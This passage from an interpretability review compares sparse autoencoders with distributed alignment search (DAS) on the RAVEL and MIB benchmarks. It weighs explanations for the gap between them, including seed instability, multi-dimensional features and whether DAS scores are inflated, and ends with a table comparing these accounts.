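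A dictionary with one latent for Paris's identity and another for France cannot meet this last condition, because any two activations that share the Paris latent also share the France latent. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of dictionary that would do best on the city test. Such a dictionary may still be learnable, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The difficulty with shared latents is closely related to the one that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes for features that always occur together, and it does not depend on how much variance the country accounts for.

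This explanation fits the results on cities better than those on multiple-choice questions. The position of the right answer varies independently of the question's subject, so the two aren't linked the way Paris and France are. Yet sparse autoencoders trail DAS by the most on answer position.

### Variables with several dimensions

A variable may need more than one direction. In some models, the months of the year lie on a ring, which takes up two dimensions. Each latent has only one direction, so a dictionary may cover the ring with many latents, each active for a few neighbouring months.

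Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents this takes. Suppose a feature fills d dimensions, its activations have length t, and only k latents can be active for it, with k smaller than d. Keeping the error below ε then requires at least a number of latents proportional to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

With one active latent and an error of 10%, this expression is 10 for a ring and 100,000 for a feature with six dimensions. A sparsity penalty can favour extra latents even when d latents would be enough. For example, reconstructing a point of length 1 midway between two perpendicular latents takes a total strength of 1.41 if those two are used, but only 1 if a single latent points straight at it.

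Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative gives each unit six directions and limits how many units are active, rather than how many directions. In GPT-2 small, a letter's own latents all missed a word 8.7% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary dictionary. For families such as weekdays and countries, average absorption fell from 46.4% to 23.9%, although that measure treats each group of six directions as one unit. The reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's performance, slightly less than the 99.6% or more preserved by ordinary dictionaries.

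The new dictionaries still minimise squared error, so the improvement is evidence that the shape of the units matters separately from the loss. It is not yet evidence about the gap to DAS, because Dalili and Mahdavi's edits made Mistral-7B more or less likely to name any month or weekday, which does not test whether one attribute can change while others stay the same.

The regional method is more relevant because it also uses subspaces and scores well on MIB. It only has to find each region's subspace, since rotating the axes within that subspace doesn't change the likelihood. But a learned mask can already combine several ordinary latents, so splitting a variable across latents does the most harm when those latents also carry other attributes.

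### Dictionaries that differ by seed

A dictionary may also lack a useful latent by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize the similarity within pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

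By this standard, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, and two smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

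If missing latents caused the gap, retraining should change which attributes a dictionary can separate, and a mask that could choose latents from several dictionaries should do much better than a mask over one. Scores do vary somewhat between training runs. But instability is unlikely to be the main cause, because the near-random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones, even though near-random dictionaries from different runs would share almost no latents by Paulo and Belrose's standard. Two of their latents that started from unrelated random directions and moved as far as allowed towards the same useful direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36.

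Instability also partly overlaps with the reconstruction account. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the fact that training can settle on many different solutions. They found that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did, so the method of enforcing sparsity also affects stability. Nelson and colleagues add that agreement on directions may not be enough, because some dictionaries allow several equally accurate sets of latent strengths for the same activations.

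### Could the DAS scores be too high?

DAS could also widen the gap by scoring better than it should. A swap can produce the right answer through a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

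y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the values from x = 5 along a direction that points equally along the first two units, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the right counterfactual answer even though the third unit has not changed, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs has switched on the second unit.

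If DAS relies on such directions, its score overstates how well the model separates a variable, and a dictionary without them may not be missing anything. Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example of such a direction in the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store". They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the log-probability gap between the two names by 47%, although swapping the layer's entire activation did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

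By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reversed the model's preference on average, and still did so after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. RAVEL and MIB make their edits there, so the MLP result is weak evidence that their DAS scores are inflated.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) also disputes the MLP result. The swap changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the log-probability gap because several components may each contribute part of a signal. Wu and colleagues object that a drop in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve that gap without changing any answers.

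Their main objection concerns the removal test. In the toy network, the third unit is the one that really carries the input, but part of its direction also has no effect on the output. Removing that part cuts the effect of the swap by 80%, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction. (Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles of the units in this example depend on the choice of axes.)

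Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Almost any direction that produces the new answer would pass this test. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

Two later papers help show how far DAS can be trusted. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could affect the answer when an edit produced unusual activations. DAS will use such a shortcut if an easy one exists. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successful edits went through the planted pathways when these pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range.

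Such shortcuts seem to be rare in ordinary models. In the same four models without planted pathways, no more than 0.8% of the successful DAS edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen's check would have caught most pathways that rely on such neurons, but it caught at most 2.6% of the successful edits through planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They also tested DAS with only a single direction. MIB uses 16 or more, which gives DAS more room to find a shortcut.

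Unusual activations also occur outside DAS. Liu and Chen note that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found them in sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the method can match any network to any algorithm if it can transform activations in any reversible way, instead of only rotating them as DAS does. In their experiments, the non-linear version reached 100% accuracy on a task with two names in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The linear version came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

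That is reassuring about ordinary DAS but not about non-linear extensions, such as the one in the competition run by Arad and colleagues. The gap between sparse autoencoders and ordinary DAS does not depend on those extensions.

### Variables that people chose

The benchmarks test variables that people find natural. A model might not separate a city's country from its other attributes, or might rely on distinctions that people have no word for. A dictionary could then describe the model accurately and still score poorly.

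Peng and colleagues use a related distinction to explain why results on sparse autoencoders conflict. The negative results they review come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Researchers cannot answer such questions with DAS alone, because they have to propose a variable before training starts.

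This is a good argument for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts, but it doesn't explain why they do badly on known ones. Peng and colleagues give separate reasons for that. For concept detection, they point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which is close to the reconstruction account. For steering, they note that asking the model for a concept works well because developers train models to follow instructions, but this is irrelevant to the comparison with DAS.

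DAS also finds many of the variables that the benchmarks test. In MIB, it reliably changes continent and answer position through a linear subspace, which is evidence that the models separate these variables from other information. The evidence is weaker for country, where DAS scores only 10 or 11 points higher than swapping the whole activation. The models may barely separate a city's country from its other attributes, so a dictionary's low score for country is less informative.

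DAS does not find every variable that researchers propose. If it did, this reply would fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a model with different post-training, using a variant of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. On new problems, the edits produced the right counterfactual answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. The rates were also low on the problems used to select the edits, at 3.1% and 9.4%. DAS also failed to find the carry in MIB's tests on Gemma.

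### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the reconstruction account and the rival accounts against four earlier observations. The PCA column refers to city attributes, and the last two columns refer to RAVEL scores.

| Explanation | Standard dictionaries trained on task prompts still trail supervised ones | Complete or nearly complete PCA also trails DAS | Adding the model's output to the loss did not help | Near-random dictionaries score as well as ordinary ones |
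|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | Fits partly: smaller features still lose out, but TopK dictionaries came close | Counts against lost information as the cause | Counts against | Fits: training on squared error may add little that edits need |
| Supervision | Fits partly: TopK dictionaries came close without labels | Fits | Fits | Fits: the masks have the same supervision |
| Several dimensions | Possible for names, which need many directions | Fits if the variable's subspace cuts across the components | Fits: each latent still has one direction | Possible: a mask can combine many directions |
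| Differences between seeds | Possible | Counts against: PCA has no random starting point | Possible | Counts against |
| DAS scores too high | Counts against: the supervised dictionary used averages, not DAS | Fits | Explains why a gap remains, but not why scores fell | No clear prediction |
| Variables the model does not use | Counts against: the circuit uses these variables | Possible, but DAS finds several of them | Possible | No clear prediction |
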